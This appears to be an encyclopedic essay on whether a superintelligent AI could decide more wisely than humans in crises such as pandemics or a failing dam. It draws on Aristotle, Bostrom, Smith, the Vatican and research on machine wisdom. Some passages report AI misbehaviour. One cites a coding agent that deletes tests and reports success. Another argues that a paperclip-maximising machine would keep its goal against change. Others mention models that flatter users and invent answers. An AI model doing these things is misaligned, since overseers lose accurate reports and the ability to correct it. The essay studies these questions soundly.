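# Whether a superintelligent AI could decide more wisely than humans in a catastrophe

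## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Whether an artificial intelligence (AI) could decide more wisely than people in a catastrophe is a question for philosophy, politics and the study of decision-making. A catastrophe here is an event that threatens very many lives or a society's functioning, such as a pandemic, a nuclear crisis or a major natural disaster. Many people think no machine could, because wisdom, long-term vision and the knowledge of right and wrong belong to humans, even if machines may calculate faster and remember more. They conclude that human judgement must prevail in a crisis. Others think that a sufficiently advanced AI could acquire everything wisdom requires, and that people have decided badly in catastrophes often enough that an AI could do better.

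### Who asserts it and who denies it

The claim is easy to find in public debate. When officials and defence leaders discussed crisis management at Rabdan Academy in Abu Dhabi in May 2026, Oleksandr Balanutsa, Ukraine's ambassador to the United Arab Emirates and a former deputy defence minister, accepted AI as an adviser but not as the decision-maker. The panel agreed that ethical judgement remains uniquely human (Khaleej Times, *'People make the call'*, 2026). Ann Skeet, who directs leadership ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, told technology executives in December 2024 that AI "doesn't have the capacity for moral reasoning" (Fortune, *Morals and human-level judgement are among the things that AI tech cannot do*, 2024). Iceland's president, Halla Tómasdóttir, wrote in *Human Judgement Is the Most Powerful Technology in the AI Age* (2026) that people must not surrender judgement,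 accountability or conscience to machines. Pope Francis said in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and his successor, Leo XIV, has written that decisions to use lethal force must stay under human control (Human Rights Watch, *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War*, 2026).

These people mean different things. Skeet thinks that machines cannot reason morally. Francis and Tómasdóttir are talking about what people should let machines do, and they could be right even if a machine reasoned superbly. Leo takes both positions. In a passage quoted by the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), he also holds that moral judgment involves conscience and so "cannot be reduced to calculation".

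The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that a superintelligence, roughly an AI far better than the best humans at almost everything intellectual, would also do better at ethics "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". His argument therefore covers moral questions with correct answers that can be found through reasoning and evidence. He extended it to policy and long-term planning, where the task is to work out which policies lead to which results, and concluded that people could delegate many decisions to such a system.

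Some in Skeet's audience went further and expected machines to surpass people at everything within decades. Ben Kite, a retired major general who once directed UK Defence Intelligence, dissented more mildly on the Abu Dhabi panel. He said that most failures in crises come from flawed human judgement rather than a lack of data, and that pressure strengthens people's biases. Kite did not ask for a machine to take command, but if he is right, people decide less wisely in crises than the claim suggests.

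### Practical wisdom

People who say that machines lack wisdom seldom define it. The most useful definition is still Aristotle's account of phronesis, or practical wisdom, in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where it is one of five states through which the mind reaches truth. Phronesis is the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and to choose well, for good ends. Aristotle defines it as "a reasoned and true state of capacity to act with regard to human goods".

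Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from other kinds of knowledge by elimination. Scientific knowledge concerns things that could not be otherwise, and a scientist demonstrates them from first principles. Decisions concern things that could go either way, so nobody deliberates about whether the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. Philosophic, or theoretical, wisdom combines scientific knowledge of the highest things with a grasp of their first principles. Aristotle remarks that Thales and Anaxagoras were reputed to have this wisdom but not to know what was good for them. His example of someone with practical wisdom is the statesman Pericles.

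Technical skill, which Aristotle calls art, deals with things that could be otherwise, as practical wisdom does. But a craftsman works to make a product separate from the work, while good action is its own end. Aristotle adds that a craftsman who makes a mistake on purpose is better than one who makes it by accident, since his skill is intact, whereas a deliberate mistake is worse in matters of practical wisdom. An engineer who floods a valley by making a deliberate mistake may still be an excellent engineer, but the choice is unwise.

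Practical wisdom also requires judging particular cases, because those are what people act on. In Aristotle's example, someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will do less for anyone's health than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. Similarly, a health minister may know that quarantine slows contagion and still have to judge whether this week's cluster of fevers is the start of an epidemic. Aristotle compares this kind of judgment to seeing that a figure is a triangle, and says that it comes with experience. This is why he thinks young people can be mathematicians but not practically wise, and why he advises listening to experienced people even when they cannot prove what they say.

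The part of Aristotle's account most relevant to machines concerns goals. He calls the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set "cleverness". Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but it also requires good goals, so Aristotle concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good. The orthogonality thesis in the AI debate similarly separates ability from goodness, claiming that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Aristotle also holds that good deliberation must be right in its goal, manner and timing, so someone who reaches the right act through a false argument has not deliberated well.

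In Book VI of the Nicomachean Ethics, Aristotle notes that people ascribe practical wisdom even to some animals that show foresight about their own lives. But he says that what is good differs for humans and for fish, and that a creature is practically wise if it looks after its own affairs well. He thought Pericles could see what was good for people in general as well as for himself, but Pericles was himself human. A machine deciding for people would have to be wise about the good of a different kind of being, and Book VI has no example of that.

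Modern researchers have kept much of this. In *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking*, Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues (2021) complain that psychologists have tended to blur theoretical wisdom, practical wisdom and cleverness. They describe phronesis as a virtue that governs the other virtues and that a person needs most when those virtues conflict, as honesty and loyalty to a friend sometimes do. In the rival model they discuss, the core of wisdom is metacognition, the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking. It is easier to imagine a machine that is wise in this second sense.

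### Superintelligence

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the ablest people in nearly every field. He counted general wisdom among those fields, along with social skills and creativity in science. He left open what such an intellect consists of and whether it is conscious. No such system exists, as far as anyone knows.

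Because the definition includes surpassing the best humans in general wisdom, a superintelligent AI would be wiser than humans by definition. A system that was brilliant at physics but no wiser than the best humans would not qualify. A sceptic can accept this and should instead dispute whether such a system can exist, arguing either that nothing could ever meet the definition or that a machine might meet every part of it except wisdom.

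Bostrom's argument that a superintelligent AI could decide more wisely than humans, and that it would arrive within the first third of this century, begins with computing power. He estimated that the human brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, projected when supercomputers would reach those speeds, and expected neuroscience to supply the software by working out how brains learn. The argument supports his conclusion about wisdom only if brains produce wisdom by computing. Many of the people who assert the claim deny that, so no estimate of processing speed will persuade them.

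Bostrom's definition also requires less of "wisdom" than Aristotle does, for whom practical wisdom takes good ends as well as ability. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom left it to the designers to set a superintelligence's original motivations, and he thought it perfectly possible that one might have the sole goal of making paperclips. That machine would still be superintelligent and have general wisdom by Bostrom's definition, but Aristotle would consider it merely clever. So the answer "yes by definition" does not extend to practical wisdom.

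### What makes decisions in a catastrophe hard

Aristotle reports a saying that one should deliberate slowly and then act quickly, but a catastrophe often leaves no time for slow deliberation. Saif Al Dhaheri, who directs the national operations centre of the Emirati emergency authority, told the Abu Dhabi panel that response teams often had 90 seconds to act during missile and drone threats. A machine has an obvious advantage when there is so little time.

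A superintelligent AI's advantage is less obvious when the information is bad. Balanutsa warned that if the metrics are wrong, everything can look fine on the screen while events go in the wrong direction, and faster processing doesn't correct a wrong metric. The extreme case is radical uncertainty, in which nobody can list all the possible outcomes or give them probabilities. Experience is also scarce, since few leaders ever face two pandemics and a machine that learns from past cases has few to learn from.

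A government also cannot proceed by trial and error in a catastrophe, as it can with a tax that it can later repeal, because it cannot recall a missile or bring back the dead. Values conflict as well. Khaleej Times describes operators who had to delay an interception because civilians were underneath. Delay protects the people below but may endanger those further along the flight path, and better tracking data would not settle how to weigh one group against the other.

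Finally, the decision is collective, meaning that it is made for a group and binds everyone in it, as with a lockdown, an evacuation or a military response. A resident who thinks a lockdown foolish is still bound by it, whereas a patient can refuse a treatment. Aristotle thought a statesman's wisdom was the same state of mind as practical wisdom, applied to the city. But someone can have that wisdom without having the right to command the city, and much of the disagreement over AI is about whether wisdom would give it that right.

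The COVID-19 pandemic had nearly all these features. Kristjánsson and colleagues note that death rates varied widely between countries while people went on disagreeing about which decisions were best. The variation suggests that the decisions mattered a good deal, but it does not show how much of the difference came from judgement, since countries also differ in wealth, luck and the age of their populations.

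### Four readings of the claim

"Machines cannot match human judgement in a crisis" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

The claim that AI lacks wisdom can be about current models or about any possible machine. In *Why Intelligence Without Wisdom Is The Real Risk Of Trusting Today's AI*, published by Forbes in March 2026, Wendy Chin writes mostly about today's AI, which she describes as extraordinarily capable but with very little wisdom. Avi Jorisch, in The Jerusalem Post, says that the AI of 2025 cannot tell right from wrong, and also that wisdom "can't be coded or automated". This second claim needs its own argument, because the failures of existing models don't prove that a later model must fail. M. J. Crockett makes the right kind of argument in *What AI Can't Know*, which is that ethical wisdom is embodied and relational and that nobody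 can program compassion.

The claim can also mean either that the AI would be wiser or that it would make better decisions. A thermostat keeps a room at the right temperature more reliably than a person would, but nobody calls it wise. If practical wisdom requires good character and the right reasons, a machine might have none and still choose actions that save more lives. Someone who cares mainly about saving lives may not mind whether the machine is wise.

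Advising also differs from deciding. Aristotle distinguishes understanding, which only judges, from practical wisdom, which "issues commands". The AI company Anthropic separates the two in practice. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the intended character of Claude, the company's family of large language models (AIs trained to predict text, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks). Anthropic wants Claude to have practical wisdom, and Lawfare, a publication on law and security, recognises Aristotle's phronesis in this aim. Yet for the current period Anthropic also wants Claude not to undermine human oversight, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning, because imperfect training may have left it with bad values or mistaken views that people need to be able to correct.

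Under time pressure, advising becomes harder to distinguish from deciding. An official with 90 seconds and no means of checking the machine's reasons can overrule it blindly or defer to it, meaning adopt its advice simply because the machine gave it. Balanutsa puts the responsibility on the person who presses the button, but that doesn't settle whether the outcome came from that person's judgement or the machine's.

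Last, "humans" may mean one leader or a whole institution. Bostrom's definition compares the machine with the best individual human brains. He explicitly excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not single intellects, though he acknowledged that they can do things no individual can. So a machine might be wiser than any president and still do worse than a good public health agency.

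A hypothetical evacuation order shows how much the answers can differ. A town of 20,000 people lies below a damaged dam. At three in the morning, an AI system estimates a 15% chance that the dam will fail before noon. A failure would kill about 1,000 people if everyone stayed, and moving everyone would kill about 10, most of them frail hospital patients. The expected death toll is therefore 150 for staying (0.15 × 1,000) and 10 for leaving. The system recommends leaving. The mayor, tired and afraid of a false alarm, would rather wait for daylight.

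If the figures are sound, the system has made the better decision, whether or not it cares about the patients. Suppose, though, that nine in ten residents would obey an evacuation order from the mayor, but only half would obey one from the system. Suppose also that deaths from the dam are proportional to the number of people who stay, and deaths from the move to the number who leave. The mayor's order would then result in about 24 expected deaths, 15 from the dam and 9 from the move. An identical order from the system would result in about 80. On these assumptions, the system's advice is better than the mayor's own judgment, but it would be a mistake to let the system give the order.

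Comparing the system with the mayor alone sets a low standard, though. A county emergency centre with a hydrologist on duty and a rehearsed plan might have evacuated the town by midnight. If the 15% figure turned out to be badly wrong, that would be a reason to distrust this system, but it would hardly show that no machine could have got it right.

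## Whether practical wisdom requires a body, a life and something to lose

Some philosophers and theologians argue that no machine could ever be wise, because it would lack experience, bodily skill, a stake in what happens, or a kind of judgment that no rule can capture. Even if they are right, this lack gives people reason to distrust a machine's decisions only if it changes what the machine chooses.

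### Experience and habit

Aristotle's reasons for denying practical wisdom to the young apply to a computer with little change. Practical wisdom requires experience of particular cases and a good character formed through habit. A machine has lived through nothing and formed no character, so it cannot be practically wise. Aristotle adds that, in subjects whose principles come from experience, the young have no conviction and "merely use the proper language", and one could easily say the same of a large language model.

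Experience matters to practical wisdom because it makes people familiar with particular situations, and a machine can get much of that familiarity from records of other people's lives. Reading about floods teaches less than living through one, but most leaders who face a catastrophe must also learn from records. A health minister with thirty years in politics may never have seen a pandemic, and will have read far fewer case histories than the machine.

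Character is harder to replace. Aristotle thinks wickedness deceives people about the goals of action, and pleasure and pain can ruin their judgment about what to do, but not about geometry. A machine that felt neither pleasure nor pain would not be corrupted in that way, but its training could still give it bad goals.

The argument has less force against the machine's decisions. Aristotle accepts that people can do everything a good person should do without being good, for example when they obey the law unwillingly. He also considers the objection that a person could obey someone wise, as sick people follow a doctor without learning medicine. Part of his answer is that wisdom is worth having in itself, as the excellence of one part of the mind. That gives people a reason to become wise, but not to refuse good advice when a dam above their town is failing.

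### Intuition and tacit knowledge

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who criticised AI from the 1960s onwards, based his argument on expert skill. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart wrote that a learner driver changes gear at a speed given by the instructor, while an experienced driver feels when to change without following a rule. Dreyfus argued that computers work by explicit rules, whereas experts respond to whole situations using bodily skills acquired through practice. On this view, a computer cannot match an expert, let alone a wise person.

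The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to explain how. If wisdom depends on such tacit knowledge, and a machine has only the knowledge that people have put into words for it, the machine cannot be wise.

Both arguments assume that a machine needs explicit instructions. The programs Dreyfus attacked did need them, but neural networks learn from examples and can recognise a face without being told how. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist who doubts that machines have judgment, explains the difference in passages quoted in Drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022). Early AI reasoned logically about neatly defined objects. Neural networks find weak correlations among huge numbers of variables, so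 they can use detail that ordinary concepts leave out. Smith compares this to counting islands, where the answer depends on how small an outcrop one includes.

Some bodily knowledge may still never be recorded in any data. A firefighter might sense from the heat and noise that a floor is about to give way, but never mention it in a report. Sensors could supply some of this knowledge, and a minister deciding on a lockdown from an office doesn't have it either. Hasselberger and Lott (2023), in *Where lies the grail?*, criticise many discussions of AI for relying on sketchy, one-sided ideas of human common sense. That is a reason not to assume a machine has common sense just because it has passed a "common sense" test.

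Unlike Aristotle's argument, these two imply that the machine will decide badly, because a system without the expert's intuition should perform worse than the expert. A machine that performs better can therefore refute them. Computers overtook the best chess players largely by searching through enormous numbers of moves, which no grandmaster does. This shows that a machine can sometimes choose better than an expert without thinking like one, though the result doesn't carry over directly to a catastrophe, because chess has fixed rules and an agreed goal.

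### Reckoning, judgment and stakes

Smith's own objection still applies to neural networks. His lecture abstract, *Reckoning and Judgment*, contrasts "reckoning", the calculating kind of rationality at which computers excel, with judgment, which is dispassionate deliberation "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". In his example, a user tells a computer to copy a file to the memory stick in a certain slot, but a trickster swaps the stick just beforehand. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick, and Smith argues that it has no means of distinguishing the intended stick from whatever is in the slot.

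Smith argues that a being with judgment knows its picture of the world can be wrong, corrects that picture against the world, and cares about the result. He thinks existing machines do none of this, so they reckon rather than judge. Borrowing a phrase from the philosopher John Haugeland, he says computers don't "give a damn". Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* says they have no "skin in the game".

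Malik (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Judgment*, applied this to COVID-19. British ministers were saying that they merely followed the science. Malik argued that even if the government knew exactly how likely children were to catch and spread the virus, it would still have to weigh more infections against lost education and further harm to disadvantaged children. He considered this a matter of judgment, which humans can exercise and machines cannot. In its headline, the newspaper concluded that AI is unfit to make life-or-death decisions.

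Malik is right that the facts alone wouldn't settle whether to open the schools, but that doesn't rule out a machine helping to settle it, or even settling it well. People could decide how much schooling is worth relative to infection and have the machine work out the consequences, in which case the people would do the caring. A machine might also weigh the two itself after studying how people have argued about such choices.

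The political theorist Pamuk (2023) gives probably the best reply in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*. She thinks Smith describes an ideal that people often fail to meet, so the human capacity for judgment isn't enough to justify keeping a human in charge. We would also need to know how often people judge well, and whether their mistakes do more damage than the machine's. She adds that a utilitarian, who thinks the right action is the one with the best total consequences, would reject Smith's division because they see working out the right action as a kind of reckoning.

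Having something to lose can also make judgment worse. A president who fears losing an election has a personal stake in a lockdown decision, and so does a mayor who would look foolish after a false alarm. Smith calls judgment dispassionate. He wants concern for the people affected and for the truth, which is different from having one's own interests at risk.

Smith's point about the world and its representation matters for the quality of decisions. If a gauge in a dam sticks at a safe level while the water rises, a system that attends only to the reading will advise everyone to stay, however well it calculates. Engineers could have it compare the gauge with rainfall and satellite images, which would catch this fault but perhaps not one that nobody had foreseen. Smith's conclusion is also narrower than Malik's, because it covers AI "as currently conceived" and leaves open what a different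 kind of machine could do.

### Phronesis and machine learning

In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons argue that a machine-learning system cannot have practical wisdom, or phronesis. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a machine could learn to respond as decent people usually do, which they call "nice teenager level" morality. But a practically wise person also knows when to break a rule and which principle should take priority when two conflict. They argue that phronesis, by definition, follows neither rules nor generalisations, while everything a machine-learning system does comes from rules or from generalising over its training examples.

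Groff and Symons give the example of allocating medical resources, where respect for the individual patient should sometimes outweigh fairness across the population, and sometimes the reverse. A developer could train a system on examples of each principle, but the system would still need a way to choose between them. If a third set of examples ranked the two principles, Groff and Symons ask whether that ranking might itself need to be ranked against others. They also discuss Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained in 2022 to follow 19 rules by their count. They say it could not resolve conflicts between the rules. Anthropic's aim of giving Claude practical wisdom is an attempt to get past this limit.

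The regress applies to people too. If a doctor needs a further principle to rank respect above fairness, she will need another to justify that ranking. Groff and Symons avoid this by crediting the wise doctor with a power of judgment that uses no such principle. They argue that a trained network could not also weigh considerations without a master rule, because it only reproduces regularities. But a human brain may also run on physical regularities that nobody could state as a moral rule. They accept that phronesis therefore requires a metaphysics in which some powers do not reduce to regular sequences of events. Anyone who rejects that metaphysics can reject their conclusion, and they concede that little of their argument will be conclusive for a utilitarian or a Kantian.

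They think the machine's decisions would suffer, and they would hesitate to let it make hard choices in combat or medicine, just as they would hesitate to let a nice teenager make them. But a definition of phronesis cannot establish how often the machine would choose wrongly, or whether it would do so more often than busy and distracted adults, who they say also deliberate badly. They also observe that machine-learning systems tend towards whatever is normal in their training data, which is more worrying because the right action in a catastrophe may be very abnormal.

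### The body and the encounter with reality

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) traces wisdom to bodily life. It argues that human intelligence grows through sensation, emotion, relationships and personal history, and that people can learn something new from an illness or a reconciliation. AI has no body and works on data, so it cannot gain wisdom in this way. The document also argues that only a person has the freedom and conscience needed to be a moral agent. A machine picks among options by criteria or statistics, while people, in Pope Francis's words, "in their hearts are capable of deciding".

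A contributor to AI and Faith replies from within religious scholarship that this view of the person should engage more with science and with how developers now build AI. The contributor notes that AI can summarise the Vatican's text about as well as a typical undergraduate in religious studies. But summarising a text about suffering is very different from learning what suffering teaches. A stronger reply starts from the Vatican's own statement that AI learns from data that include recorded human experience. Much of what an illness teaches evidently passes from one person to another in words. Oncologists who have never had cancer, for example, learn from patients what the treatment is like, and some become very wise about when to stop it.

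Giving the AI a robot body would not satisfy the Vatican, which attributes the intellect's highest powers to the soul. A reader who accepts that premise has a reason to deny wisdom to every machine. Without that premise, the argument becomes an empirical claim about what data can convey. The Vatican is more cautious here, writing at one point that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment.

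Most of this concerns what a machine is and who is responsible for its use. The Vatican grants that AI is good at combining data from many fields and modelling complex systems, and that it can help experts with complex problems. But it warns that people who rely on AI alone may lose sight of the whole. It also mentions biases and unintended side effects, which it wants developers to reduce by making their algorithms robust and transparent.

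### Wisdom as a way of handling intractable problems

A group of psychologists and computer scientists, among them Yoshua Bengio, Melanie Mitchell and Igor Grossmann, begin from what wisdom is for. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, in *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026), hold that people need wisdom for intractable problems, meaning those that do not yield to analytic techniques such as optimisation. In a textbook, every problem has a correct answer and the page supplies the information needed to find it. Life is rarely so helpful. An epidemic can contain every kind of intractability they distinguish:

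| Kind of problem | Why analysis fails | Example in an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable | The values at stake share no common scale | Lives against children's schooling |
| Transformative | The outcome changes what people want | Long isolation alters how much people value company |
| Radically uncertain | Nobody can list the possible outcomes | The effects of an entirely new virus |
| Chaotic | Tiny initial differences have large effects | One traveller infects nobody, or a whole city |
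| Nonstationary | The underlying process keeps changing | The virus mutates and people tire of the rules |
| Out of distribution | The situation lies far beyond past experience | All the data come from influenza |
| Computationally explosive | The best answer would take too much computing | Comparing every possible order of closing 3,000 schools |

A superintelligent AI would have an obvious advantage with the last of these, and perhaps some advantage when the process changes or there is no relevant experience to draw on. But more computing power would not provide a common measure for comparing lives with schooling.

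Johnson and colleagues divide the methods that wise people use into two levels. Object-level strategies produce candidate answers. Some of these strategies are heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "avoid the worst case". Heuristics often work well because they use only the most relevant information, so people who use them are less likely to mistake noise for a pattern. Another strategy is narrative thinking, in which a person builds a causal story from knowledge and analogies and uses it to predict what will happen. Others are decision technologies, which are formal procedures such as a doctor's risk score.

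These strategies often conflict. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost," for example, are both respectable advice. People therefore need metacognitive strategies to manage the others. These find the inputs that a strategy needs, resolve conflicts between strategies, and check whether an answer makes sense before it does harm.

The skills involved include knowing the limits of one's knowledge, imagining several ways events could unfold, and noticing how a situation differs from earlier ones. Others are social, such as seeking out other perspectives, deferring to people who know more, and balancing the interests of those affected. In one example, a world-class cardiologist realises that she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms and consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history. She considers whether his expertise fits this unusual case, then adopts his view.

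### Reopening schools in an epidemic

Malik's school decision shows how the scheme would work. Suppose a new virus has closed a country's schools, and the minister, or a machine in the minister's place, must decide whether to reopen them. There are 1,000 new cases a week. Each infected person infects 0.8 others on average, and each round of infection takes a week. If schools stayed closed, weekly cases would fall to about 170 after eight weeks (1,000 × 0.8⁸).

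The object-level strategies conflict over whether to open schools. "Avoid the worst case" and a story based on influenza, which children spread readily, both favour keeping them closed, while "Put children first" favours opening them. In a formal model, opening them would raise the estimated average number of people each case infects from 0.8 to 1.1, which would lead to about 2,140 cases a week after eight weeks.

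Seeking inputs means asking where the extra 0.3 came from. Suppose the figure was borrowed from influenza, and data from nurseries that stayed open for hospital workers' children suggest an increase of only 0.1. The average would then be 0.9, and weekly cases would fall to about 430. A wise decision-maker would also ask teachers and poorer families how closure is affecting the children, since the model has no figure for that.

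To resolve the conflict, the decision-maker has to judge which strategies fit this virus. The nursery data weaken the influenza story and the model that depends on it, although nurseries are not schools. Deferring to epidemiologists about transmission makes sense, but they have no special authority over how much a term of schooling is worth. One reasonable choice would be to open the youngest classes in a tenth of the districts for three weeks, because the government could close them again.

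Monitoring the outcome then means deciding beforehand what would count as failure. A group of districts that starts with 100 cases a week would have about 73 a week after three weeks if the average is 0.9, and about 133 if it is 1.1. Figures near 133 would be a reason to close the classes again. A result far below 73 or far above 133 should make the decision-maker doubt the model itself.

A machine could carry out all these steps without a body or a childhood, but the value judgment would remain difficult. Even if the optimistic estimate is right, opening every school would mean about 430 weekly cases instead of 170 after eight weeks, and the scheme provides no way to weigh the extra infections against eight weeks of lessons. Balancing viewpoints helps to identify who would bear each loss, but somebody must still choose between the losses.

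An Aristotelian would also object that a military planner could skilfully seek inputs, resolve conflicts and monitor outcomes while preparing a massacre. Johnson and colleagues partly accept this. They say that wisdom involves more than metacognition, and that most psychological models also treat concern for others as central. They suggest that even a selfish agent may often do best by promoting the common good, because it has to deal with the same partners again and keep a good reputation. That reason would apply less to a machine powerful enough not to need partners.

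### Why current models are weak and what might help

Johnson and colleagues say large language models have a rudimentary form of metacognition. Models can sort mathematics problems by the method needed and, on easier ones, tell whether a step was right. But they often invent an answer when they should say they don't know, and they are poor at judging their goals, their abilities and the strength of their evidence. Colin Allen, who leads the Machine Wisdom Project, went further, telling the University of Pittsburgh's magazine Pittwire that AI has no capacity to detect inconsistencies. The evidence Johnson and colleagues cite does not support such a broad claim. That evidence also comes mostly from studies published between 2023 and 2025, so it does not establish how the newest models behave.

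Johnson and colleagues have doubts about training because developers usually score a model's output, and an output can please a human judge for the wrong reasons. The model might then imitate a wise person's decisions without the reasoning behind them. The researchers suggest training a model first to recognise when, for example, humility is called for, and only then to act humbly. Developers could also reward a model only when both its strategy and its answer are right.

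Johnson and colleagues also suspect that the design of language models may keep them from learning metacognition, however much training they get. In humans, they think, evolution built the metacognitive abilities into the brain, while experience supplied most of the heuristics. A language model produces one word, or part of a word, at a time, with no feedback from its later layers to its earlier ones, and it does not explicitly plan ahead. This half of their case is less convincing than the other, because each word the model writes becomes part of its next input, so a model that writes out its reasoning can criticise a plan and replace it. Johnson and colleagues themselves count such written reasoning as metacognitive, though they warn that a model's account of its reasoning may not match what produced the answer.

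They propose several changes to the engineering, and some of these would matter a good deal in a crisis:

- A system could stop at set points to measure its own uncertainty, and seek outside confirmation when its confidence falls too low.
- It could label its sources by reliability and trust a source less after it has led to errors.
- A separate controller could choose between strategies, and an auditing module could look for contradictions.
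- The system could narrate its reasoning so that people can check it.
- Several independently trained AIs could debate an answer before anyone acts on it.
- Between tasks, a system could replay its earlier decisions and correct its level of confidence.

A pause for confirmation is useless to an air-defence crew with 90 seconds to act. Debate between AIs also helps less if they all learned the same mistake from the same data. Johnson and colleagues present these ideas as speculative and expect that, in the medium term, AI will support human wisdom rather than replace it. They leave open whether AI could become wiser than people and, if it did, how people would know.

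### Proposals to build artificial wisdom

The philosopher Cheng-hung Tsai argued in 2020 that artificial wisdom is possible both in principle and in practice. Tsai answers two philosophical challenges to the idea and treats practical wisdom as the seventh and highest stage in the model of skill designed by Dreyfus, a leading critic of AI. This approach is promising if wisdom is a skill, since machines have acquired many skills. But Aristotle denied that wisdom is a skill, so a defender of artificial wisdom has to explain why he was wrong or why the difference between wisdom and skill does not matter.

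Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, has a more modest goal and says he is not trying to give a machine virtue or embodied experience. He defines intelligence as optimising for a given goal, and wisdom as questioning whether to pursue that goal at all. In one of his examples, a coding agent told to clean up a collection of software deletes the tests and reports success, although the software is now less reliable. Chang would place a governing layer above such a system. Before the system acted, this layer would make explicit how far ahead the system considers consequences, whose interests it counts, and which losses would be irreversible. It would also check the action against moral limits and refer hard cases to people, who could revise its values.

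Chang considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would do all this anyway, because long-term effects and irreversible losses bear on almost any goal. He replies that pursuing a fixed goal well does not lead a machine to question the goal, and that language models still flatter users and invent answers despite having become far more capable. Greater ability has not removed those faults so far, but this doesn't show that it never will. His layer would have stopped the coding agent. It would give less clear guidance on whether to evacuate a town below a dam, where both staying and leaving could cause irreversible loss of life.

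A white paper from the University of Oxford (2024) draws a different lesson from Aristotle, recommending AI systems as "intelligent tools" that help people and communities to flourish, rather than the industry's attempt to replicate the whole range of human intellectual abilities. On this view, people need free choice to develop and exercise the virtues, and citizens should take turns at ruling and being ruled. A government that handed its decisions to a wiser machine would therefore deprive its citizens of chances to exercise the virtues and take part in ruling, even if every decision were good. This loss is easier to see in a two-year pandemic, when citizens have time to argue about the rules, than in the 90 seconds before a missile lands.

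## Whether a machine that knows right from wrong would act on it

Knowing right from wrong usually means judging correctly what one ought to do and caring enough about that judgment to act on it. Most people do both often enough that the distinction rarely matters. A machine might judge correctly without caring, so it could pass every ethics exam and still choose badly in a crisis.

### Cleverness and good ends

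Cleverness, unlike practical wisdom, serves bad goals as well as good ones. Aristotle says that a clever bad man deliberates correctly in the sense that he gets what he set out to get, but what he gets is "a great evil". For example, a minister who wanted to use an epidemic to cancel elections might plan the lockdown flawlessly.

Aristotle thought that wickedness deceives a man about what is best, so a wicked man doesn't knowingly ignore the right goal. He also disagreed with Socrates, who held that the virtues are forms of knowledge. If Socrates was right, teaching a machine enough would make it good, but if Aristotle was right, the machine would also need something like a good character before it could learn some of the lessons.

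### The orthogonality thesis

Aristotle's cleverness is close to what Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls intelligence, which is skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a machine could combine nearly any level of this skill with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake.

A search for the most effective plan can serve any goal, so skill at searching doesn't determine the goal. For example, a superintelligent machine could have the goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom admits small exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

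Bostrom argues that even an extremely intelligent machine might not form true moral beliefs, or might not act on them. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire, which would mean that knowing right from wrong isn't enough to change what a machine does. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might also become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs, or its mind might be so alien that it contained nothing like beliefs and desires. And if there are objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a machine could still plan flawlessly without being able to grasp them.

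That last answer works because Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly. *The domain of orthogonality* objects that if moral truths are self-motivating, a large part of his graph would be empty. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that judging which goals are worth pursuing could count as a form of intelligence, in which case a machine that was brilliant at making paperclips could still be rather unintelligent. That is a legitimate use of the word, but it doesn't make the machine any less effective, and Bostrom chose the narrow sense because he wanted to predict what such systems would do.

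The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, but people deciding whether to trust a machine want to know what is likely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls scenarios that completely separate intelligence from values highly unrealistic. The philosopher Peter Railton suspects that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation depends on learning to respond to its other features, and vice versa. If so, systems that became superintelligent would acquire moral abilities by default. Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a machine could have moral abilities without moral goals. It could write the best ethics papers in the world while its only goal was to make paperclips. *Arguing orthogonality published form* adds that if humans can build a human-level AI, they can give it any of an extremely broad range of goals.

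The philosophers Müller and Cannon argue that a superintelligence should be able to ask whether its goals are sensible and change them, as people sometimes do. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) accepts that it could and sometimes would, but holds that a machine whose goal is to make paperclips has a reason to keep that goal, since it would make fewer paperclips if it stopped wanting them. Dung compares the machine to a footballer who wants his team to win. If he came to want something else, he might join the other side, which would make his current team less likely to win.

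One exception Bostrom lists is an agent that has a goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that acts from compassion. Developers who wanted a machine to improve morally could give it such a goal, but the improvement would then depend on their choice as well as on the machine's intelligence.

### Moral internalism

Moral internalists hold that nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without some motivation to do it. Externalists think the motivation comes from a separate desire, such as the wish to do right, which most people happen to have.

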